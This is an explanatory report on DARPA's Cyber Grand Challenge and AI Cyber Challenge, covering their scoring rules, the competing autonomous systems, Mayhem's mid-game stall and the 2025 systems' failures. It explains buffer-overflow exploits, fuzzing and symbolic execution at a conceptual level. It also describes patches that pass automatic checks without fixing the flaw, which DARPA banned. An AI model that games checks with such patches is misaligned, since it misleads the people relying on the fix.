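# How autonomous hacking systems behaved in DARPA's Cyber Grand Challenge and AI Cyber Challenge

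## What were the two competitions, and how were the machines scored?

In the Cyber Grand Challenge and the AI Cyber Challenge, computer programs found and repaired security flaws in other software with no human help. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the United States military, organised both competitions. The first ran from 2014 to 2016 and ended in a one-day final in Las Vegas. The second ran from 2023 to 2025, with the health research agency ARPA-H as a partner, and its final lasted about six days. Seven teams reached each final. Each team entered one cyber reasoning system, the usual name for a program that finds, proves and patches software flaws on its own.

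When it announced the first winners, DARPA (2016) cited an estimate that people took ten months on average to find and patch flaws of this kind, and it hoped that machines could cut the delay to seconds.

The main difference between the two finals is that the 2016 machines attacked one another, while the 2025 systems worked separately. The 2025 systems also had large language models, which the 2016 teams lacked, and they worked on versions of real open-source projects.

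### The basic terms, in one small program

A hypothetical program greets visitors over a network. It expects a four-character password, one byte giving the length of the visitor's name, and then the name itself. It replies "Hello" followed by the name. The programmer set aside 16 bytes of memory for the name but forgot to make the program check that the stated length is 16 or less. The address where the program should continue after reading the name is stored just past those 16 bytes. A visitor who states a length of 200 and sends a 200-byte name overwrites that address. The program then jumps to a meaningless location and most likely crashes.

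The missing check is a vulnerability, a flaw that an attacker can use. An exploit is an input that uses the flaw to take control of the program or read its secrets. Here it would be a long name whose extra bytes form an address the attacker chose, so that the program continues running from that address. An exploit is harder to build than an input that only causes a crash. Both competitions asked for a proof of vulnerability, meaning an input that shows a flaw is real. In 2016 the input had to work as an exploit, but in 2025 it only had to trigger the fault.

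A patch is a change meant to remove a vulnerability without altering the rest of the program's behaviour. One line that rejects any name longer than 16 bytes would fix the greeter. A worse patch could reject only names of exactly 200 bytes, which stops the known crash but leaves the program open to a name of 199 bytes. Another could cut every name to eight letters, which removes the vulnerability but makes the program greet Maximilian as "Maximili". Both pass if the automatic checks only replay the 200-byte input and try a few short names. They are semantically incorrect patches, meaning they pass the automatic checks but miss the cause of the flaw or change the program's intended behaviour.

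A machine can look for flaws by fuzzing, which means running a program on very many varied inputs to see which make it fail. Fuzzing is quick and copes with large programs, but the greeter's password is an obstacle because its four unknown bytes allow about 4.3 billion combinations. Symbolic execution gets past such obstacles by treating the input as a set of unknowns. It follows one path through the code, collects the conditions on that path (the first byte must be this letter, the length byte must exceed 16) and solves for values that meet them all. It struggles with large programs because every branch can double the number of paths, so thirty independent branches give more than a billion. *Cyber Grand Shellphish* (Team Shellphish, 2017), an account by one of the 2016 finalists, describes this trade-off and the team's solution, a tool that ran a fuzzer and used symbolic execution when the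 fuzzer got stuck.

The 2025 teams could add a language-model agent, a large language model that works in a loop and uses earlier results to choose its tools and next steps. Given the greeter's source code, the agent might find the missing check, write a short script that produces a password and an overlong name, run it, and then read the crash report or, if the program didn't crash, correct the script. A person designs the loop and writes the instructions but doesn't specify in advance which files the agent will open or in what order.

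Predictability of action is being able to say in advance what a system will do, and predictability of outcome is being able to say what effect its actions will have. Suppose the designers of a 2016 machine had written the rule "submit a patch as soon as one passes the tests". Any submission made under that rule is a scripted choice, meaning a choice that follows from a decision rule the designers wrote. As long as the software runs as intended, they can say when the machine will submit a patch. They can't say from the rule alone whether the patch will gain or lose points, because that depends on what the opponents do and how the referee measures the patched program. An outcome can also be predictable when the individual actions aren't. Nobody can say which input a fuzzer will try a minute from now, but if the greeter had no password, one could be nearly certain that the fuzzer would soon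 crash it.

### The 2016 final

The first final took place on 4 August 2016 alongside DEF CON, a large hacking conference, on a network with no connection to the outside world. The programme page, DARPA's *CGC*, gives the length as "nearly twelve hours", but the official archive, Lunge Technology's *Cyber Grand Challenge*, lists start and end times, to the second, that are nine hours and just under 13 minutes apart. The machines played 96 rounds of at least five minutes each. Some accounts give 95, probably because the organisers numbered the rounds from 0 to 95.

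The organisers used capture the flag, a format common in contests between human hackers. Each machine managed its own server, and all the servers ran copies of the same programs. These programs, called challenge binaries, were small services that the organisers had written for the contest, each with at least one vulnerability. The machines received them only in compiled form, without the source code. There were 82 challenges over the day (a few consisted of several binaries working together), with about 15 in play in most rounds.

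The binaries ran on DECREE, an operating system built for the competition. Programs use system calls to get services from the operating system, and DECREE had only seven: to end the program, send data, receive data, wait for data, allocate memory, free memory, and get random numbers. It had no files, so a program could not store anything between runs. Ordinary operating systems have hundreds of system calls, and a tool that analyses a program has to model each one the program uses. Many members of Team Shellphish thought DECREE's simplicity was the main reason the contest was feasible with the technology of the time.

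Machines submitted exploits and patches to the organisers, who ran them. No machine could access an opponent's server directly. An exploit submitted in one round ran in the next. A patch took a round longer. If a machine submitted one in round 10, the program was out of service in round 11 and the patched version started running in round 12. During the downtime, every opponent could download the patched program and look for flaws in it. The organisers called this consensus evaluation and intended it to expose patches that only hid a flaw. Machines could also see most of the traffic reaching their servers, the crashes of their own programs, the results of their own exploits and everyone's score for the round. They could also use filters to screen incoming traffic, though few did.

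*House Rules* (Price, Zhivich and colleagues, 2018), the organisers' article on the scoring, defines two kinds of successful exploit. The first stood in for taking control of a program. It had to crash the program with two processor registers holding values the attacker had agreed with the referee beforehand, and one of these had to be the register that holds the address of the next instruction. The second stood in for stealing a secret. It had to extract four consecutive bytes from a protected page of memory whose contents changed each time the program started. In each round, a machine could make up to ten attempts at each program on each opponent's server, with no penalty for failed attempts.

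For every program in every round, a machine's score was

score = availability × security × evaluation × 100.

Availability ran from 0 to 1 and measured how well the program still worked. The referee sent each service legitimate requests mixed with exploits, so that a machine could not easily tell them apart. It recorded how many requests the service answered correctly and how much memory and time it used. Availability was the lower of the service's scores for function and performance. The first 5% of extra memory or running time carried no penalty, nor did the first 20% of extra file size. In the round of downtime after a patch, availability was zero, which made the whole product zero.

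The security score was 2 if no opponent exploited the machine's copy of the program in that round, and 1 otherwise. The evaluation score was 1 plus the fraction of the six opponents whose copies the machine exploited, so exploiting two gave about 1.33 and exploiting all six gave 2.

Three cases show how the terms combine:

- A machine that keeps its program in perfect order, fends off every attack and exploits all six opponents scores 1 × 2 × 2 × 100 = 400, the maximum.
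- A machine that leaves its program untouched, while nobody exploits it, scores 1 × 2 × 1 × 100 = 200.
- A machine that leaves its program untouched, while somebody does exploit it, scores 1 × 1 × 1 × 100 = 100.

An idle machine could therefore earn half the maximum score if its opponents failed to break in. The do-nothing baseline is the total an entrant would have earned by submitting nothing, and it is a better point of comparison for the 2016 scores than zero.

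The organisers knew about this feature. At the 2015 qualifying event they had used a harsher formula. Machines had 24 hours to work on 131 binaries, and a patched binary scored nothing unless it stopped at least one exploit that the program's authors had prepared. Price and colleagues explain that they dropped the prepared exploits for the final because those would probably have stopped working once the machines began replacing their programs. An unpatched program was then in danger only from the other six machines, so a patch's value depended on how well the opponents could attack, which no team could measure beforehand.

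DARPA also withheld part of the scoring formula to stop anyone from gaming the performance measurement. It told teams how much slowdown it would allow without penalty, but not how steeply it would penalise anything beyond that. Team Shellphish complain that this left "an astonishing amount of uncertainty" about patching. Price and colleagues concede that the secrecy led some teams to model the performance measure wrongly. A designer could therefore know exactly when the machine would submit a patch but have little idea how the patch would affect the score.

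The final standings were as follows.

| Place | System | Team | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mayhem | ForAllSecure | 270,042 |
| 2 | Xandra | TECHx | 262,036 |
| 3 | Mechanical Phish | Shellphish | 254,452 |
| 4 | Rubeus | Deep Red | 251,759 |
| 5 | Galactica | CodeJitsu | 247,534 |
| 6 | Jima | CSDS | 246,437 |
| 7 | Crspy | disekt | 236,248 |

The first three teams won $2 million, $1 million and $750,000. Mayhem took first place although it was out of action for most of the second half. In *the only winning move*, the blogger fuzyll (2016) calculated from DARPA's raw data that perfect play would have earned 568,800 points. The winner earned a little under half of that. The last-place score was only about 13% below the first. The scoring formula explains much of that closeness, since every machine earned many points just for keeping programs running, and skill added relatively few.

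### The 2025 final

In the second competition, all the systems worked on the same code, but they could not attack one another or see one another's work. The task was closer to a maintainer's job than to a hacking contest, because each system had to find the flaws in a project, prove they existed, and fix them before a deadline.

DARPA scheduled the scored round to open on 26 June 2025. *Buckle up, Buttercup, AIxCC’s scored round is underway!* (2025), posted by the finalist Trail of Bits on 2 July, describes the round as in progress, and DARPA announced the results on 8 August at that year's DEF CON. Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026) give the fullest account of the event in *SoK* (short for "systematisation of knowledge", a kind of survey). They had access to the organisers' database, all seven systems' code and the teams themselves. Several of them had competed, some for the winning team,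 and others worked for the company that ran the event. These ties gave them unusual access, but are also a reason to treat their judgements of rival systems with some care.

By their count, the systems ran for 142.7 hours on 53 challenge projects. A challenge project is a version of a real open-source project, usually with planted vulnerabilities. The originals included the download tool curl, the network analyser Wireshark and the PDF library PDFBox, and the largest had 4.9 million lines of code. Five of the 53 challenges were used for research and not scored. The 48 scored challenges came from 24 projects, 14 written in C and 10 in Java, and contained 63 planted vulnerabilities. In 16 of the scored challenges, a flaw could be anywhere in the code. In the other 32, the system received a proposed change to the project and had to find what that change had broken or exposed. Flaws that nobody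 had planted also counted if a system could prove them.

Each team could spend $85,000 on cloud computing and $50,000 on commercial language models. No team used up either sum. Team Atlanta spent the most, about $103,000 in all, and Lacrosse the least, under $8,000. The rules are in DARPA's *AIxCC Final Competition Procedures and Scoring Guide* (2025). Once the round opened, the organisers cut off the teams' access to their own cloud accounts so that nobody could intervene. The systems could reach only the competition's servers, the approved language models and whatever they needed to build and run the code. DARPA threatened to disqualify any team that tampered with the infrastructure, used a rival's resources or submitted patches that hid a fault without repairing it. As an example of such a patch, the guide describes one that stops a program from freeing the same piece of memory twice by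 deleting every instruction that frees memory.

A system could earn points with four kinds of submission.

| Submission | What it had to do | Points if immediate | Points at the deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof of vulnerability | Make the project crash, reliably, through a supplied test program | 2 | 1 |
| Patch | Remove a vulnerability and pass the project's tests | 6 | 3 |
| Assessment | Judge whether a bug report from the organisers was correct | 1 | 0.5 |
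| Bundle | Link a proof, a patch or a report that concern the same flaw | Up to 7 | Depends on the parts |

Zhang and colleagues explain that patches earned the most points because the organisers weighted each submission by the developer time it would save. Patches were also harder to get right than the table suggests. The organisers pooled all the crashing inputs for a given flaw, from every team and from the people who wrote the challenge, and a patch had to stop every one. A system could lose the points for a patch because a rival had found a second way to trigger the same bug. The systems affected each other's scores in no other way, and none of them could see this happen or respond to it. A team could, however, score with a patch for a flaw it had never triggered. At the 2024 semifinal, a patch had needed a proof of the flaw from the same system, which hurt systems that were better at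 repairing flaws than at finding them.

The organisers sent 13 reports for assessment, five of which were wrong. The reports used SARIF, a standard format that tools use to describe suspected flaws. Bundles were the only submissions that could score below zero, which happened if any link in one was false.

The first three kinds lost value steadily as time passed. The multiplier was

τ = 0.5 + (time remaining) / (2 × total time),

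so it began at 1, stood at 0.75 halfway through and ended at 0.5. For assessments the clock started when the report arrived.

A second multiplier punished careless submissions. If r is the share of a system's submissions on a challenge that were accurate, its total for that challenge was multiplied by

1 − (1 − r)⁴.

At r = 0.9 this is 1 − 0.1⁴ = 0.9999, so a system with one inaccurate submission in ten lost almost no points. At r = 0.5 it is 1 − 0.5⁴ = 0.9375, a loss of about 6%. The curve falls steeply only below that, and at r = 0.25 a system kept 68% of its points. Inaccurate submissions included crashes that the organisers couldn't reproduce, patches that failed to build or fixed nothing, surplus patches for a flaw already fixed, and wrong assessments. Duplicate proofs did not count against accuracy. Patches that built correctly but failed the project's tests were also exempt, since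 human developers often resubmit after failed tests.

For example, a system that proves a vulnerability halfway through the time allowed earns 2 × 0.75 = 1.5 points. If it submits a working patch at the three-quarter mark, it earns another 6 × 0.625 = 3.75. Linking the two in a bundle adds half their sum, 2.625, for a total of 7.875. If the system had also sent three useless patches, half of its six submissions would have been inaccurate, and the total would have dropped to about 7.38. Because three wrong guesses lowered the total by only about half a point and a right one could add several, systems could guess a fair amount, and each team had to decide in advance how much.

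DARPA's results announcement, *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025), reports that the seven systems together found 54 of the 63 planted vulnerabilities and patched 43. They also found real flaws that nobody had planted. DARPA counted 18 of these at the time, and Zhang and colleagues later counted 25.

| Place | System | Team | Points | Design |
|---|---|---|---|---|
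| 1 | Atlantis | Team Atlanta | 392.8 | Many independent bug-finders and eight patching agents side by side |
| 2 | Buttercup | Trail of Bits | 219.4 | Fixed workflows, with language models only where older tools fall short |
| 3 | RoboDuck | Theori | 210.7 | Language-model agents in charge of most steps |
| 4 | FuzzingBrain | All You Need IS A Fuzzing Brain | 153.7 | Simple structure, 23 separate language-model strategies |
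| 5 | Artiphishell | Shellphish | 135.9 | 53 components under a custom scheduler |
| 6 | BugBuster | 42-b3yond-6ug | 105.0 | Mostly conventional fuzzing, with language models in support when searching for bugs |
| 7 | Lacrosse | Lacrosse | 9.6 | A central task distributor for fuzzers and several language models |

The top three teams received $4 million, $3 million and $1.5 million. The accuracy multiplier decided second place. Before it was applied, RoboDuck had about 227 points to Buttercup's 220. RoboDuck then lost 16 points for inaccurate submissions and finished third, which cost its team $1.5 million.

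These scores are far more spread out than those of 2016, with the winner scoring about forty times as much as the last system. The main reason is a difference in the rules. In 2016, a machine that stopped submitting still collected points for programs that kept running, but in 2025 it would have earned nothing more. Several of the seven systems stopped submitting or lost parts of their work to bugs, and Zhang and colleagues attribute most of the gap between the scores to stability. The table is therefore a poor guide to which system was best at finding and fixing flaws.

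## Why did Mayhem stop in the 2016 final, and how did it still win?

Around the middle of the final, Mayhem fell behind the contest's clock and began submitting answers for rounds that were already over. The organisers' interface rejected them, so for hours nothing Mayhem did affected the game. It still won because it had built a lead of about 9,000 points before the trouble started, and because an idle machine scored more in the rest of the game than most of the working ones.

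### How Mayhem worked

Mayhem began as a research project at Carnegie Mellon University. *Unleashing MAYHEM on Binary Code*, by Cha, Avgerinos and colleagues, describes an early version that searched compiled programs by symbolic execution and attached a working exploit to every flaw it reported. One of the main problems was following many paths through a program without running out of memory. David Brumley, a co-author, later helped found ForAllSecure, which entered Mayhem in DARPA's contest. Brumley's *The Cyber Grand Challenge and the Future of Cyber-Autonomy* (2018) reports that Mayhem found 13,875 new bugs in the 37,391 programs of Debian, a version of Linux, and that 250 of its exploits opened a command prompt.

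Brumley's group first looked for the single best technique, but concluded during the contest that this was a mistake. They added a fuzzer named Murphy. The symbolic execution engine kept the name Mayhem, which can also refer to the whole machine. Defense One's *Artificial Intelligence Just Changed the Future of Information Security* (2016) quotes the team explaining that the fuzzer and the engine exchanged test inputs through a database, each storing the inputs that reached interesting parts of the code.

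In the greeter program described earlier, the symbolic engine might solve for the four-character password and store an input that contains it. Murphy would then keep that password and try thousands of different names after it, until one longer than 16 bytes crashed the program. Either tool alone would have taken longer. Brumley credits fuzzing with 67% of the bugs Mayhem found in the contest and symbolic execution with 33%. But he adds that these figures count only the tool that finally uncovered each bug, and that the symbolic engine had often led the fuzzer to the right place.

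The designers also made the symbolic engine favour paths on which the programmer had already made a mistake, even a harmless one. When a program crashed, Mayhem looked for more bugs nearby. It also moved computing power towards programs in which it kept finding bugs, because the team didn't know whether DARPA would supply ten programs or a thousand.

Other components tried to turn the crashing inputs into exploits that the referee would accept. Another set wrote two kinds of patches. Hardening added general protections to a program whether or not Mayhem had found a flaw in it. One is the stack canary, a known value placed in memory just before a stored address. If an overlong name overwrites the canary, the program detects the change and stops before it jumps to the attacker's address. Targeted patches added a check where a particular bug occurred, like the length check missing from the greeter.

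Mayhem began generating its own regression tests as soon as a program arrived. These are inputs that exercise the program's normal behaviour, so a change in the output reveals damage. Mayhem replayed them on each candidate patch, measured the slowdown and chose a patch, or none if the expected penalty was too high. It often chose none, and by Team Shellphish's count it patched only 10 of the 82 challenges.

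In *The DARPA Cyber Grand Challenge With David Brumley* (2019), a ForAllSecure podcast transcript, Brumley recalls that the team installed the system the night before the final and that humans made no decisions after that.

### The silent rounds

Mayhem started well, exploiting ten different programs in the first 49 rounds, while no rival exploited more than six. Mechanical Phish attacked fewer programs but hit them more often, so it had more successful exploits in total over that period (206 to Mayhem's 185).

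The fullest account of what happened next comes from the team's interviews with Vamosi in *Inside DARPA's Cyber Grand Challenge*, an episode of ForAllSecure's own podcast. Vamosi identifies two of the engineers only as Tyler and Ned. They are presumably Tyler Nighswander and Ned Williamson, who co-wrote *The Mayhem Cyber Reasoning System* (Avgerinos, Brumley and colleagues, 2018).

During the game, the organisers gave the teams records of the network traffic. Tyler noticed that Mayhem had sent nothing in one round, which was alarming because it was supposed to send something every round, even if only decoy traffic. It sent nothing in the next two rounds either. The team couldn't look inside the machine, but they could read its temperature and power consumption. It was still drawing a lot of power, so it was evidently still running, although several reports call the episode a crash.

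Tyler thinks it was DARPA's officials who told the team that Mayhem was trying to submit updates for finished rounds. He gives the example of a machine still working on round 58 when the game had reached round 60. The interface rejected anything that late. Tyler says Mayhem briefly recovered near the end of the day, with a submission that was about ten rounds out of date but this time was for a program still in play. That is plausible, since programs stayed in the game for about 17 rounds on average. But Tyler doesn't explain why the interface accepted this submission after rejecting more recent ones.

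The organisers paused the game for an audit. They found no fault in the hardware or the contest's own software, and refused to let the team restart the machine. Mike Walker, who ran the programme for DARPA, said Mayhem "had simply stopped playing the game".

Accounts differ on when Mayhem stopped and for how long, with estimates ranging from about 30 of the 96 rounds to about 56. TechSpot's *Mayhem is a machine that can automatically detect, exploit, and patch cybersecurity vulnerabilities*, which summarises an article by Brumley, places the crash 40 rounds into the final. Team Shellphish date Mayhem's last successful exploit to round 49 and say it was offline for most of the second half. The news site Dark Reading reported that it crashed "more than halfway" through. Defense One reported that it was out of action for about half of the rounds, while fuzyll says it was idle for only the last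 30 or so.

fuzyll's table allows a closer estimate because it lists each machine's score in every round beside what a machine that did nothing would have earned. In round 49, Mayhem finished exactly 100 points below this do-nothing baseline. A machine loses exactly that much from a round of downtime for a patch when opponents are exploiting the program, so Mayhem had probably submitted a patch in round 48. From round 50 to round 70 it was usually a few points below the baseline, which would fit some of its patched programs running slightly slowly. Those programs then left the game, and Mayhem's score matched the baseline exactly from round 71 to round 94. In the last round it was again 100 points below, which fits the late submission that Tyler remembers.

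On this reading, Mayhem was idle for about 45 rounds, close to Defense One's figure. The earlier date of round 40 may also be reasonable, because a machine that gradually falls behind doesn't fail at a single moment.

### What could have caused it

The team has several theories about why Mayhem stopped but never established which was right. They kept few logs because they couldn't have used them to fix anything during the contest.

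Tyler's fullest explanation is that data arrived faster than Mayhem could take it in, so each round began with a larger backlog than the last. fuzyll also attributes the failure to Mayhem taking too long to receive data. A small shortfall is enough to cause this. If a machine needs 5% longer than a round to process one round's data, it will be two rounds behind after 40 rounds, and every answer from then on will be late. Because the delay builds gradually without anything having to break, a short test would not reveal it.

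Tyler also mentions that a disk in the main database machine may have failed and slowed the machine down. Since the fuzzer and the symbolic engine exchanged their work through a database, a slow disk could have delayed much of the system. DARPA's audit is some evidence against this, but it might have missed a disk that still worked, but slowly.

Ned suspects a fault that appeared only after the system had been running for a certain time. The team had never done a complete run as long as the final, so they would not have seen it.

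These explanations are compatible, because a slow disk could have caused the backlog, and a growing backlog is a fault that appears only in long runs. The backlog has the best support, because it directly accounts for the late answers and a similar problem affected another finalist, Team Shellphish's Mechanical Phish. A bug made that machine download all the recorded network traffic every minute, and the volume soon overwhelmed it. The team found afterwards that it had analysed traffic from only the first 15 rounds and had played on without the traffic analysis.

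Ned calls the fault "a really normal issue", the kind that engineers usually find and fix when they introduce a system gradually. The designers could have foreseen that a long run might overload their machine, but without a rehearsal of the same length they could hardly have predicted that it would happen during the final, let alone in which round. Their rules for attacking and patching didn't help, because they covered only what Mayhem would do while its data was up to date.

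### Where the winning margin came from

Mayhem finished with 270,042 points, 11,542 more than the 258,500 that fuzyll gives as the score for doing nothing. The table below adds up the round-by-round scores to show when Mayhem earned those points. It also gives the same figures for Xandra, the runner-up, and the average number of programs per round that at least one machine exploited.

| Rounds | Mayhem compared with baseline | Xandra compared with baseline | Programs exploited per round |
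|---|---|---|---|
| 0–6 | −92 | −1,411 | 2.6 |
| 7–29 | +11,793 | +6,154 | 4.8 |
| 30–38 | +226 | −1,733 | 1.2 |
| 39–95 | −385 | +526 | 2.1 |
| Whole game | +11,542 | +3,536 | 2.7 |

Mayhem earned slightly more than its whole margin in 23 rounds, about a quarter of the game. It did best in round 22, scoring 3,219 points against a baseline of 2,400. From round 39 on, it never scored above the baseline.

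The last column explains much of this. Under the scoring formula, an idle machine earned 200 points for a program that nobody could exploit, and an active machine could earn no more. Skill could therefore give a machine an advantage over an idle one only on programs that somebody could exploit. There were nearly five of these in an average round between rounds 7 and 29, but the number later fell, and in rounds 38 and 39 no machine exploited anything.

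Mayhem's advantage had therefore almost disappeared before the failure, even on the earliest date given for it. This also makes the scores a poor guide to when the failure began, because in a round with nothing to exploit, a working machine that leaves its programs unchanged scores the same as a stalled one.

More programs became exploitable later in the game, and a working Mayhem would probably have earned some points from them. While stalled, it also couldn't defend itself. By Team Shellphish's count, opponents exploited Mayhem's programs 106 times after the first 49 rounds, and Mayhem lost 100 points each time. But in an average round nobody broke into about 85% of its programs, and those still earned 200 points each. They also ran perfectly, since most of them were in their original state.

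Xandra was the only machine that outscored Mayhem over rounds 39 to 95, and it gained just 911 points. The other five fell further behind Mayhem, and Mechanical Phish ended that stretch nearly 7,000 points below the baseline.

Mayhem's lead over Xandra grew during this period, from 9,003 points after round 39 to 10,204 after round 83. Xandra then cut the lead to 8,006 by the end, gaining about 180 points a round. At that pace, Xandra would have needed another 44 rounds to win.

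According to Vamosi's interviews, the team decided that they must have lost and began handing out their spare T-shirts. The public saw a shortened replay, so Alex Rebert, the team's leader, had to talk on stage about a growing lead when he already knew that the machine had stopped. His colleagues started to realize that they might still win only when the scores came up during the show. Rebert later said that being down and not patching had been "a pretty good strategy" because there were so few exploits.

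Yet Mayhem's designers understood the scoring rule as well as anyone, and had built the system to patch a program only when the benefits outweighed the drawbacks. They didn't know how many working exploits their opponents would have, and the effect of the failure on the score depended on that number. Brumley's 2018 article credits the victory to Mayhem's mix of techniques and its decisions about patching, and doesn't mention the failure.

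### How well would a machine that did nothing have done?

fuzyll's baseline comes from a short calculation. Count each program in each round as one unit, and there were 1,422 units in the game. In 259 of them, at least one machine exploited at least one opponent. fuzyll assumes that the same exploit would have worked on an idle machine, which would then have earned 100 points for that unit and 200 for each of the others:

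100 × (2 × 1,422 − 259) = 258,500.

A team that did nothing would have finished third, behind Mayhem and Xandra, and won $750,000. The other five finalists scored less than that, largely because they lost points because of their patches.

fuzyll doesn't conclude that the game was badly designed. On this view, the result reflects how hard the task was and how incomplete the machines were. An idle team had only its rivals to fear, and they could break into few programs.

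The calculation has two weaknesses, which fuzyll points out. First, it relies on the official scores, and fuzyll could not check how the organisers had arrived at each one, although DARPA audited the results before confirming the winner. Second, the data record only successful exploits. If a machine attacked a program after all its opponents had patched it, the attack would have failed and gone unrecorded, even though it would have worked on a machine that never patched. The true baseline would then be lower than 258,500.

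Team Shellphish made their own estimate with an imaginary idle entrant called "Team NOP", after the computer instruction that does nothing. fuzyll had counted only the rounds in which an exploit succeeded. Shellphish were harsher and assumed that once an exploit had worked against any team, Team NOP's copy of that program was exploited in every later round until the program left the game. Team NOP scored 255,678 points, 2,822 fewer than fuzyll's version, and still came third.

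Team Shellphish raise a similar objection to their own figure, that teams might have held back exploits because every opponent had already patched the program. They think this was rare because Mayhem patched only 10 programs, so an attacker nearly always had at least one unpatched target.

Mayhem's failure allows a further check that neither analysis uses. Mayhem was idle from round 71 to round 94, and it scored exactly what fuzyll's formula predicts for an idle machine. Any exploit that worked on an original program could have succeeded against Mayhem in those rounds and would then have appeared in the data. Invisible exploits are therefore mainly a concern for the earlier rounds.

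Team NOP finished third, only 1,226 points ahead of Mechanical Phish, which would have overtaken it with 13 more successful attacks on different programs or in different rounds. Both calculations also leave the other teams' scores unchanged, but a real idle entrant would have been an easy target. A machine could earn up to 33 points in a round for each extra opponent it exploited, and Mechanical Phish, which captured more flags than any other machine, would have been well placed to benefit.

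## Which systems failed in the 2025 final, and what caused the failures?

DARPA held the semifinal of the AI Cyber Challenge in August 2024, a year before the final. DARPA ran about 40 systems on versions of the same five projects: the Linux kernel, the web server Nginx, the database SQLite3, the automation server Jenkins, and Tika, a tool that extracts text from documents. DARPA (2024) reported that the systems together found 22 planted vulnerabilities and patched 15 of them, 11 in C code and four in Java. They found flaws in all five projects and repaired flaws in four. Team Atlanta's system also found a bug in SQLite3 that nobody had planted.

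lkmidas, in *Two-year Recap*, gives the number of planted flaws as 59, which means that the systems found 37% of them. In the final the share rose to 86% (54 of 63), but the two events aren't closely comparable. The semifinal systems had roughly four hours for each project, and their budgets were hundreds of times smaller.

lkmidas belonged to 42-b3yond-6ug, the university team that built BugBuster, and describes a breakdown in the semifinal. BugBuster was the only system to find a flaw in the Linux kernel, yet on one or two of the other projects it did nothing at all. The logs showed that those projects had failed to build, because of errors the team had never tested for, and BugBuster couldn't get past them. For the final, the team decided to keep its system simple and stable and to avoid untried techniques. Trail of Bits also put reliability among its reasons for rebuilding Buttercup almost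 from scratch, according to Trail of Bits' *DEFCON AIxCC Stage Talk*. Both systems still had serious faults in the final.

### What went wrong in the final

The organisers released the final's tasks in seven phases. Zhang and colleagues found that Buttercup, RoboDuck and Lacrosse had severe stability problems, and that three of the other four systems lost part of their work to bugs. The table lists these faults and the points each system earned for proofs and patches. The last column gives cloud computing spending, from figures Trail of Bits (2025) published after the results.

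| System | Main fault | Points for proofs | Points for patches | Computing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atlantis | Did no work on one Java project | 79.6 | 171.0 | $73,900 |
| Buttercup | Score levelled off after phase 3 | 52.4 | 100.9 | $18,500 |
| RoboDuck | Score levelled off after phase 4 | 54.3 | 101.6 | $20,300 |
| FuzzingBrain | No breakdown reported | 52.3 | 68.8 | $63,200 |
| Artiphishell | Wrong budget setting for language models, among other faults | 47.8 | 54.3 | $54,900 |
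| BugBuster | Bug in submitting patches | 70.1 | 14.2 | $38,700 |
| Lacrosse | Central scheduler ran out of memory | 1.5 | 4.9 | $7,100 |

The faults are better established than their causes. Each system spread its work over many computers, and the teams chose which records to send to the organisers. Zhang and colleagues therefore offer their explanations only as the most likely hypotheses.

The three systems on the list of severe failures also spent the least on computing, as would be expected if they stopped working early. This gives the list some independent support, but it isn't proof, because the designs needed different amounts of computing and idle machines can keep adding charges after a system stalls. Trail of Bits presented Buttercup's low spending as a sign of efficiency.

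### Buttercup and RoboDuck

Buttercup relied on fuzzing to find flaws. Language models wrote short Python programs that produced promising starting inputs for the fuzzers. Four agents, working in a fixed order, identified the cause of a flaw, planned a repair, wrote it and reviewed any failure. The team avoided the most expensive reasoning models because it believed that cheaper ones would be good enough if people had divided the work well.

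RoboDuck depended much more on language models. A conventional tool first listed thousands of suspected flaws without running the program. A small model then gave a yes-or-no answer for each one, and the software used the probability of a "yes" to discard most of them. An agent then examined the rest. According to lkmidas's summary of an interview with the team, about half of the suspected flaws that remained after this step were false, compared with 99.99% of the original list. Another agent wrote a script to trigger each flaw. Theori (2025), the company that built RoboDuck, described it as the only finalist with a complete method of producing proofs without fuzzing.

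Although the designs had little in common, Zhang and colleagues suspect the same task stopped both. In phase 3 the organisers released a challenge based on Wireshark, the largest project in the final, with 47 test programs. One build took up 20.9 gigabytes, but a system could need about a terabyte of disk space. Keeping a separate copy of the build for each test program would explain the difference, since 47 × 20.9 is about 980 gigabytes. Once a disk is full, a system can't build anything else or save new inputs, so one oversized task can stop work on all the others.

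RoboDuck may have had less disk space to begin with. According to its records, language models were still working on phase 1 tasks during phase 3, which suggests that it wasn't clearing finished work. But a lack of disk space fits Buttercup's failure better than RoboDuck's, because RoboDuck's score kept rising for another phase.

Neither team's public account establishes what caused the failures. Trail of Bits reported 28 vulnerabilities and 19 patches, credited its second place largely to accuracy, and didn't mention that Buttercup had stopped gaining points. The company wrote soon after the ceremony, before DARPA had released all the records, and may not have known. Theori's engineers did recognise the general risk of failure. CTF Radiooo's *01B* (2025) is a podcast interview from July, when the run was over but the results were still secret. Its notes mention the "potential brittleness"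 of the system.

The designers could have foreseen this failure more precisely. The organisers built their challenges on OSS-Fuzz, a public collection of open-source projects already set up for fuzzing. A team that had built the largest projects in the collection and measured their disk use would have discovered the problem Wireshark could cause. But the team would still have had to guess that Wireshark would appear and that it should measure disk space.

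### Lacrosse

Lacrosse was an updated version of a system almost ten years old. One central program assigned tasks to several hundred fuzzing agents. The worker computers all ran the same code and communicated only with the central program. lkmidas thought this design saved the trouble of connecting many specialised parts, but it also meant that nothing could continue without the central program.

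That program ran out of memory and could not recover, according to Zhang and colleagues' summary of the team's post-mortem. By the end, Lacrosse had submitted more than 1,200 proofs, all for the same vulnerability. Zhang and colleagues don't say whether the duplicates helped to fill the memory. Lacrosse's entire score of 9.6 points came from one proof, one patch and the bundle that linked them.

The duplicates probably also lowered the score slightly. They didn't count as inaccurate, but lkmidas explains that only the last of a set of duplicates earned points, and points fell with time. Lacrosse received 75% of the full value for its proof and 82% for its patch. Later copies replacing the original would explain why the proof earned a smaller share than the patch even if it was submitted first.

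The team had built Lacrosse to switch to another language model if one failed or reached its usage limit. Lacrosse could also combine the answers of several models, but neither feature helped when the scheduler crashed.

### The systems that kept running

Atlantis, the winner, was the system most deliberately divided into separate parts. Team Atlanta built three bug-finding systems, one for C, one for Java and one for both, and gave them different methods and as little as possible in common, so that if one failed, the others could carry on. The C system modified programs heavily when building them, which gave it more information but made a failed build more likely. The multi-language system did not modify the build.

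This worked well overall, but not for poi, a Java library for Microsoft Office files. Zhang and colleagues found that on both poi tasks Atlantis sent only "heartbeats", regular signals that a program is still running, and did no visible work. Two of the three bug-finders should have been able to handle Java, so either both failed or something they shared did. Team Atlanta doesn't mention the failure in its account of its victory. The failure probably had little effect on Atlantis's score. No team patched any of the seven flaws planted in poi, so the loss was mainly in proofs, worth at most 14 points before bundles.

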